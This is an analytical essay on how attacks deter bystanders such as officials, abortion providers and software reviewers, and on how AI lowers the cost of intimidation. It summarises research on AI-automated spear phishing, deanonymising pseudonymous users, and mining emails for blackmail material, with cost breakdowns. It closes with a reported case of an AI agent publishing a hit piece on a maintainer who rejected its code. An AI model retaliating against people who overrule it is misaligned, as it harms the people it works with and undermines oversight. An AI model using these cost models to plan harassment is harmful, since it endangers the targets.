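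The law gives many decisions to one person, such as a mayor, a county's chief election official or the judge assigned to a case, so people can't take them to someone else. Unlike a patient seeking care, a voter can't go to another county to register. When the FARC drove 222 Colombian mayors from office, residents couldn't ask the mayor of a safer town to sign their permits. For these decisions, k is 1 in the redundancy calculation, however many qualified people live nearby.

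Legislators can raise k by naming deputies who may act when the holder of a post can't or won't. A deputy in the same office has probably read the same threats, so an official from another part of the state would provide better protection. The deputy also needs authority in advance, because an election office must count votes and certify results by fixed dates and a replacement appointed two months later would come too late. Abortion patients also had a deadline, which may be why births rose only among women who were in early pregnancy around the time of an attack and had little time to find another clinic.

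In the longer run, a post created by law may be filled again sooner than a private service resumes, because a county has to find someone to run its elections, but nobody had a duty to reopen Tiller's clinic.

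## How many attacks does it take?

A single murder seems to have been enough to lower the education level of newly elected politicians in neighbouring Italian towns, while the imprisonment of 49 well-known Saudis did not quieten their prominent peers. The number of attacks alone can't explain this difference. Bystanders respond to what they learn from attacks about their own danger, so the number needed to deter them depends on how much danger they already thought they were in and on whether they see the targets as people like themselves.

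### One reviewer's estimate

Suppose the software reviewer thinks that refusing bad code gives her about a 0.1 per cent chance of being attacked each year, but isn't sure. A Beta distribution describes an uncertain belief with two numbers that work like counts. Beta(1, 999), which has an average of 1/1,000, is roughly the belief of someone who has watched 1,000 reviewers for a year and seen one of them attacked.

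She then learns how many reviewers suffered an attack this year. She adds the attacks to the first number and the reviewers left alone to the second. If attackers struck k out of n reviewers, her new estimate is:

p = (1 + k) / (1,000 + n)

Suppose also that an attack would be as bad for her as losing $20,000 (L), and that reviewing properly is worth $50 a year to her (b). She stops when p × L exceeds b, which here means when p is above 0.25 per cent.

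| What she learns | New estimate | Expected loss per year | Does she stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.1% | $20 | No |
| 1 attack among 2,000 reviewers | 0.067% | $13 | No |
| 1 attack among the 20 reviewers most like her | 0.196% | $39 | No |
| 2 attacks among those 20 | 0.294% | $59 | Yes |
| 7 attacks among 2,000 | 0.267% | $53 | Yes |
| 100 attacks among 2,000 | 3.4% | $673 | Yes |

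One attack among 2,000 reviewers reassures her, because her original estimate led her to expect two. A campaign of 100 attacks easily deters her, but seven would be enough, or two if they fell on the 20 people she thinks resemble her. If every reviewer shares her beliefs and hears about all the attacks, seven could deter almost 2,000 people, while the two would deter at most 18.

In practice she may not know how many reviewers were not attacked, since news of an attack rarely mentions them. If she compares the one attack she has read about with only the 20 colleagues she can think of, she will overestimate the risk even if her arithmetic is correct. Her estimate will rise to 0.196 per cent when it should have fallen to 0.067 per cent.

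The attacker's motive also affects which victims people see as similar to themselves, and in politics they may judge similarity by party. KRCU's *Illinois Professor* (2026) describes research by the political scientist Alexandra Filindra, in which nearly 80 per cent of respondents considered safety concerns legitimate when officials from their own party raised them, compared with about 30 per cent when the officials were from the other party. If officials think the same way, a threat against a Democrat may do little to alarm a Republican doing the same job in the next county.

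The more evidence a bystander has behind her estimate, the more attacks it takes to change it. A colleague who also starts at 0.1 per cent, but with ten times as much evidence, has the belief Beta(10, 9,990) and would stop only after 21 attacks among the 2,000. But old evidence is useful only if the danger stays the same from year to year. One arrest could frighten foreign academics in the United States, even though the government had left people like them alone for decades, because they had good reason to think its policy had changed.

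### When one attack is enough

A more severe attack can deter the reviewer even if it lowers her estimate of her own chance of being attacked. Suppose she learns that an attacker has ruined one reviewer out of 2,000, and realises that an attack would cost her $200,000, ten times what she had assumed. Her estimate of p falls to 0.067 per cent, but her expected loss rises to $133 a year, so she stops.

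This works only because the severity surprises her. If she had always known that an attack would cost $200,000, her expected loss would have been $200 a year, and she would never have taken the job for a benefit of $50. If she already knew how severe an attack would be, one attack among her 20 closest peers would make her stop only if the loss were between $25,500 and $50,000. A smaller loss would not be enough to make her stop, and she would not have taken the job if the loss were larger.

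Under the rule, doubling the chance of an attack has the same effect as doubling the loss. Research on crime suggests that people don't weigh the two equally. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the consequences. Durlauf and Nagin found very substantial evidence that certainty deters crime, but little evidence that harsher punishment has a strong effect. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between the two. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier essay by Nagin, adds that even draconian punishment is ineffective if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. This counts against the example of the ruined reviewer, who stops because of a less than one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack.

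Severity could matter more in deterring bystanders to an attack than in deterring criminals, because bystanders may know more about what could happen to them. The National Institute of Justice explains that harsher sentences fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, so doubling a sentence may not change what they believe. But a reviewer who has read that a colleague lost her job and moved house after an attack knows how severe the consequences can be. The evidence from abortion clinics also suggests that severity matters, since the few murders seem to have reduced services far more than other attacks did.

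Experience also affects how people judge risk. Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes an essay in which Nagin reports that novice offenders and people who have never offended think the risk of punishment is higher than experienced offenders do, and that people adjust their estimates according to whether they get caught. In the Beta model, a reviewer's own ten years without trouble would barely change the estimated risk, because they would add only ten observations to 1,000. But if reviewers give their own history as much weight as offenders seem to, someone who has refused bad code for ten years without trouble may ignore news that frightens a newcomer.

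### Who overcomes fear

In one case, people already doing a dangerous job were harder to deter than potential recruits. Becker and Rubinstein (2004) reported in a preliminary draft of *Fear and the Response to Terrorism* that suicide bombings in Israel made people less likely to become bus drivers but did not make serving drivers more likely to quit. This pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since murders of journalists in Mexico left the profession there younger.

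Becker and Rubinstein wanted to explain why terrorism changes behaviour so much when the chance of being harmed is so small. CAUSEweb's *How people respond to terrorist attacks*, which summarises a magazine article on their work, reports that passengers flew 30 per cent fewer miles on American domestic flights in October 2001 than in August, before the attacks of 11 September. Some of that fall was probably seasonal, because August is a holiday month, but air travel was still below its 2001 peak two years later.

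The usual explanation is that people overestimate small risks. Becker and Rubinstein argued instead that fear spoils the activity itself, so that a bus ride is less pleasant even when the passenger arrives safely. People can learn to control this fear, but doing so takes effort, which is worthwhile only for those who gain a lot from the activity. In the terms used here, a simplified version of their idea is that a bystander holds back when:

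p × L > b / F

F is 1 for someone who feels no fear, and rises with the danger and with how vivid it seems. Effort spent on controlling fear brings F back down.

Suppose that fear reduces the benefit the reviewer gets from her work by a quarter, from $50 to $37.50. One attack among her 20 closest peers is now enough to stop her, because her expected loss of $39 exceeds that benefit. If she overcame the fear, she would be about $11 a year better off reviewing than not, so she will try only if overcoming it costs her less than that. A colleague who values the work at $500 a year loses $125 to the same fear, so he has more reason to overcome it, though he would keep working even if he failed.

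The Israeli data fit this pattern. In the month after a suicide bombing on a bus, the number of bus passengers fell by roughly 20 per cent, but frequent passengers rode as often as before. This finding held after Becker and Rubinstein accounted for income, age and education. Regular coffee shop customers also kept their habits, while moderate customers cut back sharply. The draft cites similar behaviour in France during the "mad cow" crisis of 1996, when people who ate a lot of beef kept eating it.

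These results are good evidence that people with a large b don't stop, but weaker evidence that they have overcome their fear. A commuter without a car may be as frightened as everyone else but have no other way to get to work.

The later version of the study, *Fear and the response to terrorism* (Becker and Rubinstein, 2011), gives publicity a large role. It found that suicide attacks had a large effect on days with regular media coverage but almost none when a weekend or holiday followed. The difference was clearest among less educated families and occasional users. A change in the real risk can't explain this, because a bomb on the eve of a holiday is as much evidence of danger as any other. People may have heard less about the attack, or may have had time to calm down before they next needed a bus. The later version also accepted that fear distorts people's beliefs about risk, which the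 earlier draft had played down.

### The doses in the main studies

The studies of deterrence cover very different numbers and kinds of attack, and some did not measure bystanders at all.

| Study | Attacks | Exposed group | Were bystanders measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Siegel | Imprisonment of 49 prominent Saudis over seven years | About 8.5 million accounts that had engaged with them, and 14 prominent peers | Yes |
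| *AAUP v. Rubio* | Five central arrests in 2025, amid wider threats of deportation | Non-citizen academics in the US | Yes, but only witnesses for the plaintiffs |
| Kempner | One list of 157 scientists | Researchers seeking NIH grants on similar subjects | No |
| Daniele | 43 murders of politicians | Potential candidates in about 1,350 Italian municipalities | Yes, through newly elected politicians |
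| Jurado and Morales | 45 killings of journalists over 11 years | Mexican journalists | Partly, through victims' outlets and the profession as a whole |
| Jacobson and Royer | First attacks in 140 counties, mostly arson, bombings and acid | Other abortion providers in the county, typically about three | Partly, since clinics that were attacked and clinics that weren't are counted together |
| Becker and Rubinstein | Repeated suicide bombings | Israeli bus passengers and coffee shop customers | Yes |

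Some of these attacks were rare at a national level. The Italian murders, spread over 27 years, affected about one municipality in 850 in a given year. But a potential candidate in the victim's town, or the next one, would probably have thought about a much smaller group. Similarly, the median American county where a clinic was attacked had four abortion providers, so the first attack typically struck one of a handful of providers there.

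None of these studies compared the effects of one, five and 50 otherwise similar attacks. Jacobson and Royer came closest. Of the 140 counties, 68 suffered only one attack and 15 suffered more than five, including Harris County in Texas, which suffered ten. When Jacobson and Royer estimated the effects of successive attacks separately, the first had about the same effect as in their main results, but the estimates for later ones were too imprecise to be useful. More than 60 per cent of second attacks came in the same year as the first or the year after, which makes their effects hard to separate. One serious attack was therefore enough to reduce local services, but it isn't clear how much later attacks added to the reduction.

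### Getting used to threats

American local officials receive threats far more often than the reviewer in the example. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University has surveyed them regularly with CivicPulse since 2022. In an early round, nearly one in five said they had been threatened in the previous three months, and a third had been harassed, according to KVPR (2023). At that rate, their yearly risk of being threatened is almost 80 times the risk at which the reviewer gives up. Most officials stay, so the typical threat must harm them much less than a $20,000 loss would harm the reviewer, or they must value the work much more than she does.

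People can get used to frequent threats by learning that most lead to nothing worse, which lowers L, or by learning to control their fear, which lowers F. In a study of Southern California described in The Fulcrum, many officials called verbal attacks a routine part of public service. But a group can seem to get used to threats when nobody in it has, because the people who minded most have left.

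The 2024 surveys by Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative suggest that officials' worries depend on more than how often they are attacked. Hostility was steady in the first half of the year, but significantly more officials worried about future attacks after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July. In the next round, significantly more reported insults and harassment, yet fewer were worried. One shooting aimed at a presidential candidate seems to have worried local officials more than a rise in abuse against themselves. However, each round covered only about 400 local elected officials and 200 school board members, and the approaching election may also have affected their answers.

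*Societal responses to continued endemic terror* (Stecklov and Goldstein, 2010) used traffic volumes and fatal accidents to test whether Israelis got used to terrorism between 2001 and 2004. It found that people were still reacting to attacks several years into the violence. This fits the idea that people adapt to mild attacks but continue to react to severe ones.

Even threats that officials regard as routine may affect their work. In the third quarter of 2025, hostility was level with the previous quarter, but the Bridging Divides Initiative found that its effects on officials' willingness to take part in political and civic life had mostly grown. High-profile assassinations that year (Princeton SPIA, 2026) may have made ordinary threats seem more serious.

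In the latest survey, more than half of officials had already experienced hostility in 2026, and 76 per cent said that concern about it made them less willing to take part in at least one activity, KRCU reports. If 55 per cent had experienced hostility, then at least 21 per cent of officials were less willing even though they hadn't experienced any this year. Some of them may have been targets in earlier years, but the rest would be bystanders. The activities include posting on social media as well as working on controversial topics, so the 76 per cent doesn't measure how much public business suffers. The survey also asked officials how willing they were to act, and didn't record what they did.

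Recorded incidents have also increased. Midthun and Spear (2026), in *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials*, report that the Princeton group counted 14 per cent more threats and harassment in 2024 than in 2023, and 74 per cent more than in 2022. Most of the increase therefore came in 2023, when the count rose by about 53 per cent. Slides by Hiller (2026), who directs the group, show that hostility has stayed high since 2022 and that incidents have spiked around high-profile events.

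But the incident count captures only a small part of what officials experience. The Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2025) recorded just over 25 events in December 2024, far fewer than expected if almost one in five officials receives a threat every three months. Filindra told KRCU that officials avoid talking about threats because they fear attracting more. Their silence may protect them, but it also keeps their colleagues from learning how common threats are. If learning this would have raised colleagues' estimates of p, the silence limits indirect deterrence.

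### When each departure adds to the danger

The reviewer's risk can also depend on how many of her colleagues keep working. If an attacker makes the same number of attacks each year and some reviewers withdraw, those who remain face a greater risk, which may lead more of them to withdraw.

Suppose 2,000 reviewers know there will be four attacks a year, each costing the target $20,000. Each reviewer's expected loss is $40 a year. The reviewers fall into five groups of 400, who value the work at $35, $45, $60, $90 and $250 a year.

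| Reviewers left | Expected loss for each | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $40 | The 400 who value the work at $35 |
| 1,600 | $50 | The 400 who value it at $45 |
| 1,200 | $67 | The 400 who value it at $60 |
| 800 | $100 | The 400 who value it at $90 |
| 400 | $200 | Nobody |

Four attacks a year deter only 400 people at first but eventually drive out 1,600. Three a year would drive out nobody, because the expected loss would be $30. Near such a threshold, one extra attack can greatly increase the number of people who leave, and an observer who had seen three attacks drive nobody out would have no warning of this.

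The departures are also hard to reverse. If the attacker later cuts back to two attacks a year, the 400 remaining reviewers each face an expected loss of $100, and nobody who left has reason to return. The expected loss falls to $50 only when he cuts back to one attack, which brings back those who value the work at $90. Their return spreads the risk over more people, and the others follow. It would have been easier to stop the cascade at the beginning, by replacing the first 400 people who left with recruits who valued the work at more than $40.

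A cascade like this depends on the attacker making a fixed number of attacks and aiming them all at whoever is left. A contributor who attacks only people who refuse his code will make fewer attacks as refusals become rarer, so the risk to each remaining reviewer need not rise. It may still rise if the remaining reviewers also refuse code that their colleagues would have refused, as other doctors took over some of George Tiller's patients.

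The data on clinic attacks show no sign of a local cascade. Jacobson and Royer found that the number of providers outside hospitals fell for about two years after a county's first attack, then resumed its earlier trend from a lower level. In a cascade, it would have kept falling. But nearly half of those counties were never attacked again, so in many places the remaining providers did not face a persistent attacker.

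## What does an intimidation campaign cost, and how far has AI lowered the price?

In the example of the 2,000 software reviewers, seven attacks were enough to make almost all of them stop. Whether anyone carries out those attacks depends partly on what they cost. Preparing an attack based on facts about one person used to take hours. Language models can now do much of that work for a few cents, but an attacker still has to get people to notice the result and stay out of court, and AI has done less to lower the cost of either.

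### Mass attacks and personal attacks

Most internet users take few precautions, yet few come to harm in any given year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) explains this by comparing two imaginary criminals. Carl runs attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, such as spam. Klara puts work into each victim, so attacking twice as many people costs her twice as much.

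One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If it broke even, it also cost about $2,800. An attacker who spent the same sum on an hour's work per victim, at the minimum wage, would reach 386 people. The spam campaign reached about 900,000 times as many.

Klara succeeds more often, but not nearly often enough to catch up. Herley cites an experiment with phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone trustworthy to get people to click a link or give up a password. Generic emails fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, which is 4.5 times as many. On the spam campaign's figures, personalising an email would pay only if it added less than two thousandths of a cent to the cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a related Microsoft paper, notes that some people protect their bank accounts with their dog's name. Finding out the names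 of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

Klara does best to look for victims who are worth much more than average, provided she can tell who they are. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have above-average wealth, so she ignores nearly everyone. People in exposed jobs are easier to identify, but most were still protected because attacking them personally would have taken too many hours.

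In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the same choice as one between depth and breadth, and argue that language models could let an attacker have both.

### The five costs of an attack

An attacker has to choose a target, research her, produce the material (a threat, an accusation or a file of private details), get the right people to see it, and risk prosecution or a lawsuit.

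The "Nuremberg Files" show how much labour an intimidation campaign once took. In the late 1990s American anti-abortion activists compiled by hand a list of over 200 abortion providers and published it on a website. The site's owner struck through the names of providers whom extremists had murdered and greyed out those they had wounded. The hard part was identifying the providers and collecting details about them, which depended on sympathisers willing to work for nothing. Choosing targets was easy because anyone who performed abortions qualified, and writing the page was easy too. The legal risk turned out to be large. In 1999 a jury awarded more than $100 million against activists connected with the site and with a series of "wanted" posters, although the courts later cut the sum.

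### Research and writing

Phishing studies provide the best measurements of how AI changes the cost of research and writing, because a personalised phishing email needs both. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looked people up online, wrote each person an email and sent it. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, by offering to send them "targeted marketing emails", and divided them at random into four groups. Of those sent ordinary spam, 12 per cent clicked a link. The figure was 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for the fully automated emails, and 56 per cent when a person checked and corrected the AI's work.

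Heiding and colleagues also did the same work by hand for four people, spending about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing each email. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, which they use elsewhere in the study, that time would cost about $19 per person. The tool did both tasks for about four cents.

At 23 minutes a person, researching 200 abortion providers would take 78 hours, or about two working weeks. The real list probably took much longer, because doctors who fear violence try to be hard to find, whereas Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field.

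The equal click rates are limited evidence that AI can match human experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by 20 points or more. The human experts also wrote a single email about a research project and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. The experiment therefore shows that individually tailored AI emails did as well as one good email aimed at university people in general, but not that AI can match an expert who has studied the target. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates.

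A much larger experiment did make that comparison, and the humans did better. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Given only email addresses, their system searched the web, built a profile of each person and wrote a message.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
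|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

The AI emails cost about three cents each. Writing 100 personalised emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or roughly $4 an email at the American wage. An attacker cares more about the cost per click, which is about $17 by hand and 30 cents with AI. On these figures, AI makes an email about 140 times cheaper and a click about 57 times cheaper.

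Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on their own hardware, so better models might narrow the gap with human writers. The staff had also received training materials a week before the emails started, which should have made them more careful.

Among people who received AI-personalised emails, those with the most public information about them clicked about half as often as the rest. Czybik and colleagues found that when the AI had a lot of material, it paraphrased more and strayed from the facts that would have made the message convincing. This may give some protection to judges and senior officials, who have a lot written about them online. But a stronger model might not have this weakness, and the lower click rate may just mean that prominent people are warier of email.

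More personal detail seems to make phishing emails slightly more convincing when it is accurate. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that contained up to four levels of detail about the workers, from the name of their workplace to a project they shared with a colleague. Each extra level made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. Vague or wrong details made people suspicious. In another user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also tended to find the more personalised emails less suspicious.

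All these studies measured trust, but an intimidating message works differently. A phishing email fails if the recipient realises that a stranger sent it, whereas a threat that names her daughter's school may frighten her more for that reason. Click rates therefore can't show how many people a threat would frighten. The cost of researching a target is the same, though, because both kinds of attacker need the same facts.

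Mistakes also have different consequences in intimidation than in phishing. Heiding and colleagues' tool profiled the wrong person 4 per cent of the time. Each such mistake costs a phisher four cents, but someone who wants to punish a particular decision may frighten a namesake who had nothing to do with it. If such errors became common, bystanders would have less reason to be cautious, because caution would protect them less.

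### Finding people who use pseudonyms

Anonymity protected Colombian judges and Mexican crime reporters, and a pseudonymous colleague could issue refusals in the software reviewer's place. AI can now cheaply identify the people behind some pseudonyms. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written and asked it to identify the writer.

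The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67 per cent), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess in most of the remaining cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost between $1.50 and $6. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same task.

These users were easier to find than people who are trying to hide, because they had published their own names and so had no reason to keep quiet about their employer or home town. As a harder test, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before releasing them. The agent named 11 of the 33, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be correct but couldn't confirm them.

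People who have written more online are easier to identify. In a further experiment, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of Reddit users who discussed films into two halves and tried to match them up again. Allowing one wrong match in ten, they matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both halves, and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A pseudonymous reviewer who has argued about code in public for ten years is in more danger of being identified than one who only ever clicks "accept" or "refuse". The method can't be used against a judge who signs with a number and never posts anything.

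### Finding something to use against them

An attacker who wants to blackmail or shame someone needs a secret. Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models find such secrets, using half a million emails that became public after the energy company Enron collapsed. They gave a model the emails of 150 employees, one employee at a time, and asked it to describe the people each employee wrote to. Without being told what to look for, the model found that one married man was having an affair with a colleague.

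Only one of the models tested could do this search reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or perhaps $20 to $50 per employee. A person reading more than 3,000 emails per employee, at ten seconds each, would need about nine hours, which would cost over $300 at the average American wage. AI made the search much cheaper, but still too expensive to run on everyone in the hope of finding something.

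Searching images was worse value. Carlini and colleagues had a model look through a million pictures from the web at about a cent each, and found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. That works out at over $800 for each of the 12.

These attacks also require access to the private emails. Someone who wants to embarrass an official usually has only public records, old posts and court files, which are free to search but less likely to contain anything the official would pay to hide. But a campaigner who has already chosen one target can afford to spend $50 on her, even if a criminal looking for profitable victims can't.

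### Getting noticed and avoiding punishment

A private threat is cheap to deliver. Heiding and colleagues estimate that sending an email costs about one cent, mostly for new web addresses to replace those that spam filters block. When Czybik and colleagues tested a university's filter, it flagged one of 3,949 phishing emails.

Public attacks need an audience, and AI doesn't give people more time to read. Suppose the users of a software project will read 50 accusations a year against its reviewers. An attacker who publishes 50 may have all of them read. If he publishes 5,000, the other 4,950 only turn up in searches for a reviewer's name, though that can still hurt her when she applies for a job. The accusations also compete for attention with everything else that AI helps people publish. Private threats avoid this problem, but bystanders don't hear of them unless the targets speak up.

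The risk of punishment can grow with the number of attacks. If each attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of leading the police to the attacker, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

111 attacks: 1 − 0.999¹¹¹ = 10.5 per cent

5,000 attacks: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent

Automated attacks also tend to resemble one another. Czybik and colleagues note that defenders who had seen a few of their emails could have blocked the rest by sender name. Police could use similar patterns to connect thousands of threats, each too minor to investigate alone.

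AI lowers the attacker's risk in other ways. The activists behind the Nuremberg Files needed helpers, any of whom might have talked to the police or testified in court, while someone with an AI agent can work alone. AI also lets an attacker write to targets in their own language from a country that won't extradite him, where he has little to fear however many messages he sends.

### What $10,000 buys

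Suppose, using invented figures, that attacking one person by hand costs $90, or about two and a half hours' pay at the average American wage. A $10,000 budget then covers attacks on 111 people. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the same budget covers 5,000.

The price falls that far only if all five costs come down. The table divides the $90 among the five and shows what happens if AI lowers only the first three. The last cost is what the attacker spends to stay hidden.

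| Cost per target | By hand | AI cheapens choosing, research and writing | AI cheapens everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | $5 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Research | $45 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Producing the material | $20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Getting it seen | $10 | $10 | $0.40 |
| Staying hidden | $10 | $10 | $0.40 |
| Total | $90 | $21.20 | $2 |
| Targets for $10,000 | 111 | 471 | 5,000 |

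In the middle column, AI cuts the cost of research and writing by 98 per cent, but the attacker can reach only about four times as many people as before. Even if the first three costs fell to zero, he could reach only 500. The right-hand column is realistic for private messages from someone the police can't act against. The middle column better fits a public smear that needs readers and comes from someone who could lose his job over it.

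The table also leaves out the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that their tool took 260 hours to develop, which would cost $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. An attacker with $10,000 couldn't afford it. The tool saves $88 a target compared with doing the work by hand, so he would need at least 184 targets to recover the cost of building it. That estimate dates from 2024, and AI systems have since become much better at writing software, so building such a tool probably costs less now. Czybik and colleagues already describe their system as straightforward to build.

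### When the attacker doesn't want money

Most research on the cost of attacks assumes that the attacker wants to make a profit. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, another Microsoft paper, says that financially motivated criminals must "make profit in expectation". Heiding and colleagues' figures show how hard this is. On their middle assumptions, an expert's phishing email earns $1.73 on average and takes half an hour, which works out at $3.46 an hour, less than the average Russian wage of $5.47. An AI email earns about the same but takes a minute of human time, so it can be profitable, though the sender would need about 10,000 targets to recover the cost of the tool.

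Heiding and colleagues set aside attacks meant to cause disruption, because it is hard to put a price on what such attackers gain. The rule for deterrence has the same form, but the benefit comes from what people stop doing:

n × v > F + N × c

Here N is the number of attacks, c is the cost of each one and F is the cost of setting up. The number of people who change their conduct is n, and v is what the attacker would pay to change one person's conduct. In a campaign of intimidation, n can be much larger than N because bystanders may also change their conduct, whereas a phisher's victims are always among the people he writes to.

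In the reviewers' example, seven attacks at $90 each deter nearly 2,000 people for $630, or about 32 cents per person. With AI, the seven attacks would cost $14. An attacker who badly wants to stop 2,000 reviewers and would pay $14 would very likely pay $630 too. Where a few attacks frighten everyone, intimidation was already cheap before AI, and the price probably never held attackers back.

Cheaper attacks make the most difference if bystanders don't react, because the attacker then has to frighten all 2,000 reviewers one by one. By hand this would cost $180,000. At $2 a target it would cost $4,000, which one angry person with some savings could afford.

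A deterrence campaign can also succeed despite failures that would ruin a phisher. A phishing email that nobody clicks earns nothing, but a clumsy threat may still alarm the target's colleagues if she shows it to them. Publicity, which harms a fraud, may be what someone trying to frighten bystanders wants. But he risks a backlash, which can make n negative, so that each dollar he spends sets him back.

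Someone with a cause may also not count his own time as an expense. The people who compiled the Nuremberg Files didn't need to be paid for it. For attackers like these, AI saves less money than the calculations suggest, but it does the work of other volunteers, so a person who could never have persuaded 20 people to help in their spare time no longer needs them.

### Will it keep getting cheaper?

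The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen fast. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because they were larger and reasoned more before answering.

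An attacker who only needs what AI could do in 2024 therefore benefits from the falling price. If searching the Enron emails for affairs cost $3,000 in early 2025, a five- to tenfold drop in price would bring that down to between $300 and $600 a year later. Further price cuts hardly matter for simple emails, because once the writing costs four cents, even a free model would save the attacker only four cents and leave the delivery cost and the risk unchanged.

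Prices are usually quoted per token, a fragment of a word, but cheaper tokens don't guarantee a cheaper result, because the model may use more of them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how the price of a completed task had changed, adjusted for quality. The best estimate was a rise, but the margin of error included a large fall. The study had prices per task for only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

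Long tasks can still be expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on computing tasks that take them an hour and a half on average and cost an average of $48 each. Most of the money went on tasks the agents never solved, and the cost per solved task ranged from $19 to $838, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most expensive, costing an average of $101 on the tasks it solved and $664 on those it didn't.

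These are programming tasks, so they give only a rough idea of what a long campaign would cost. But they suggest the $2 figure covers only a short attack, in which an agent looks someone up and writes one message. An agent that pursued the same person for weeks, opening accounts, answering her replies and looking for new material, could cost more than the $90 of human labour it was meant to replace. Attackers might use one anyway, because a person doing the same work could get bored or have second thoughts.

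### When anyone can accuse anyone

An accusation is persuasive partly because making one used to take some trouble. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reviewers have done something seriously wrong, and that somebody exposes half of them, which gives ten true accusations. If attackers also make five false ones, a reader who can't tell them apart should believe an accusation with a probability of:

10 / (10 + 5) = 67 per cent

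If false accusations become cheap and attackers make 200, the figure falls to:

10 / (10 + 200) = 5 per cent

The attackers have made 40 times as many accusations, but each is now worth little. Herley describes a similar effect in the market for stolen passwords and hijacked computers, where automated attacks increased supply so much that prices fell.

The numbers are invented, and real readers may be slow to adjust. People who don't know how easy accusations have become to produce will go on believing them as often as before. People may also believe accusations against a reviewer who refused their code because they want to. The ten true accusations lose credibility along with the false ones, so the people who deserved exposure benefit most from the increase in false accusations.

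Threats can lose force as they become cheaper to produce. In the past, a letter that mentioned the target's street and her daughter's school showed that someone had spent hours on her, and a person who would do that might do something worse. If the same letter costs $2, it shows very little about what the sender might do. But the threat loses force only if the target knows how cheap such letters are, and she would still be taking a risk by dismissing one, because a few senders mean what they write.

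Attacks that don't depend on being believed remain effective when AI makes them cheaper. A home address is just as accurate when a machine finds it, and a violent stranger can use it however little it cost to find. The target of a lawsuit has to answer it even if everyone thinks it is baseless.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, give reasons to doubt that readers will learn to ignore accusations that are cheap to produce. They warn about "swarms", groups of AI agents that work together and imitate people in online communities. They cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and argue that propagandists can produce more content without losing credibility.

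A swarm of agents could overcome both the limit on attention and the loss of belief. People choose what to read partly based on what others are discussing, and agents can produce that discussion. Readers also trust an accusation more when several people seem to have made it independently. If 50 accounts with different histories each describe a bad experience with the same reviewer, a reader who would dismiss any one of them may conclude that the complaints have some basis.

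Schroeder and colleagues describe a danger without measuring it, and they say its eventual effect isn't settled. Their argument also assumes that readers will keep treating a crowd of strangers as evidence. If people come to expect swarms, 50 unknown accounts may persuade readers no more than one would, and readers would rely more on people they know. That would help the reviewer with her colleagues, who have worked with her for years, but it would help less with a future employer who knows her only from search results.

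An experiment could measure how quickly readers adjust. Researchers could tell half the participants that software can produce accusations for $2 each, then show everyone the same accusation against an invented official. They could vary whether the accusation came from one account or 50, and ask participants whether they believed it and whether they would hire the official. Both questions are needed because an employer with other good candidates might turn her down over an accusation that had only a 5 per cent chance of being true.

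## Have AI agents deterred anyone so far?

Scott Shambaugh is a real counterpart to the invented software reviewer. He volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an article attacking his character. His post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and its three follow-ups give the fullest account of what happened. He never accepted the code, and a month later he was still volunteering. The case shows that an agent can personally attack someone in an exposed position, but not that such attacks deter people.

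### The refused code

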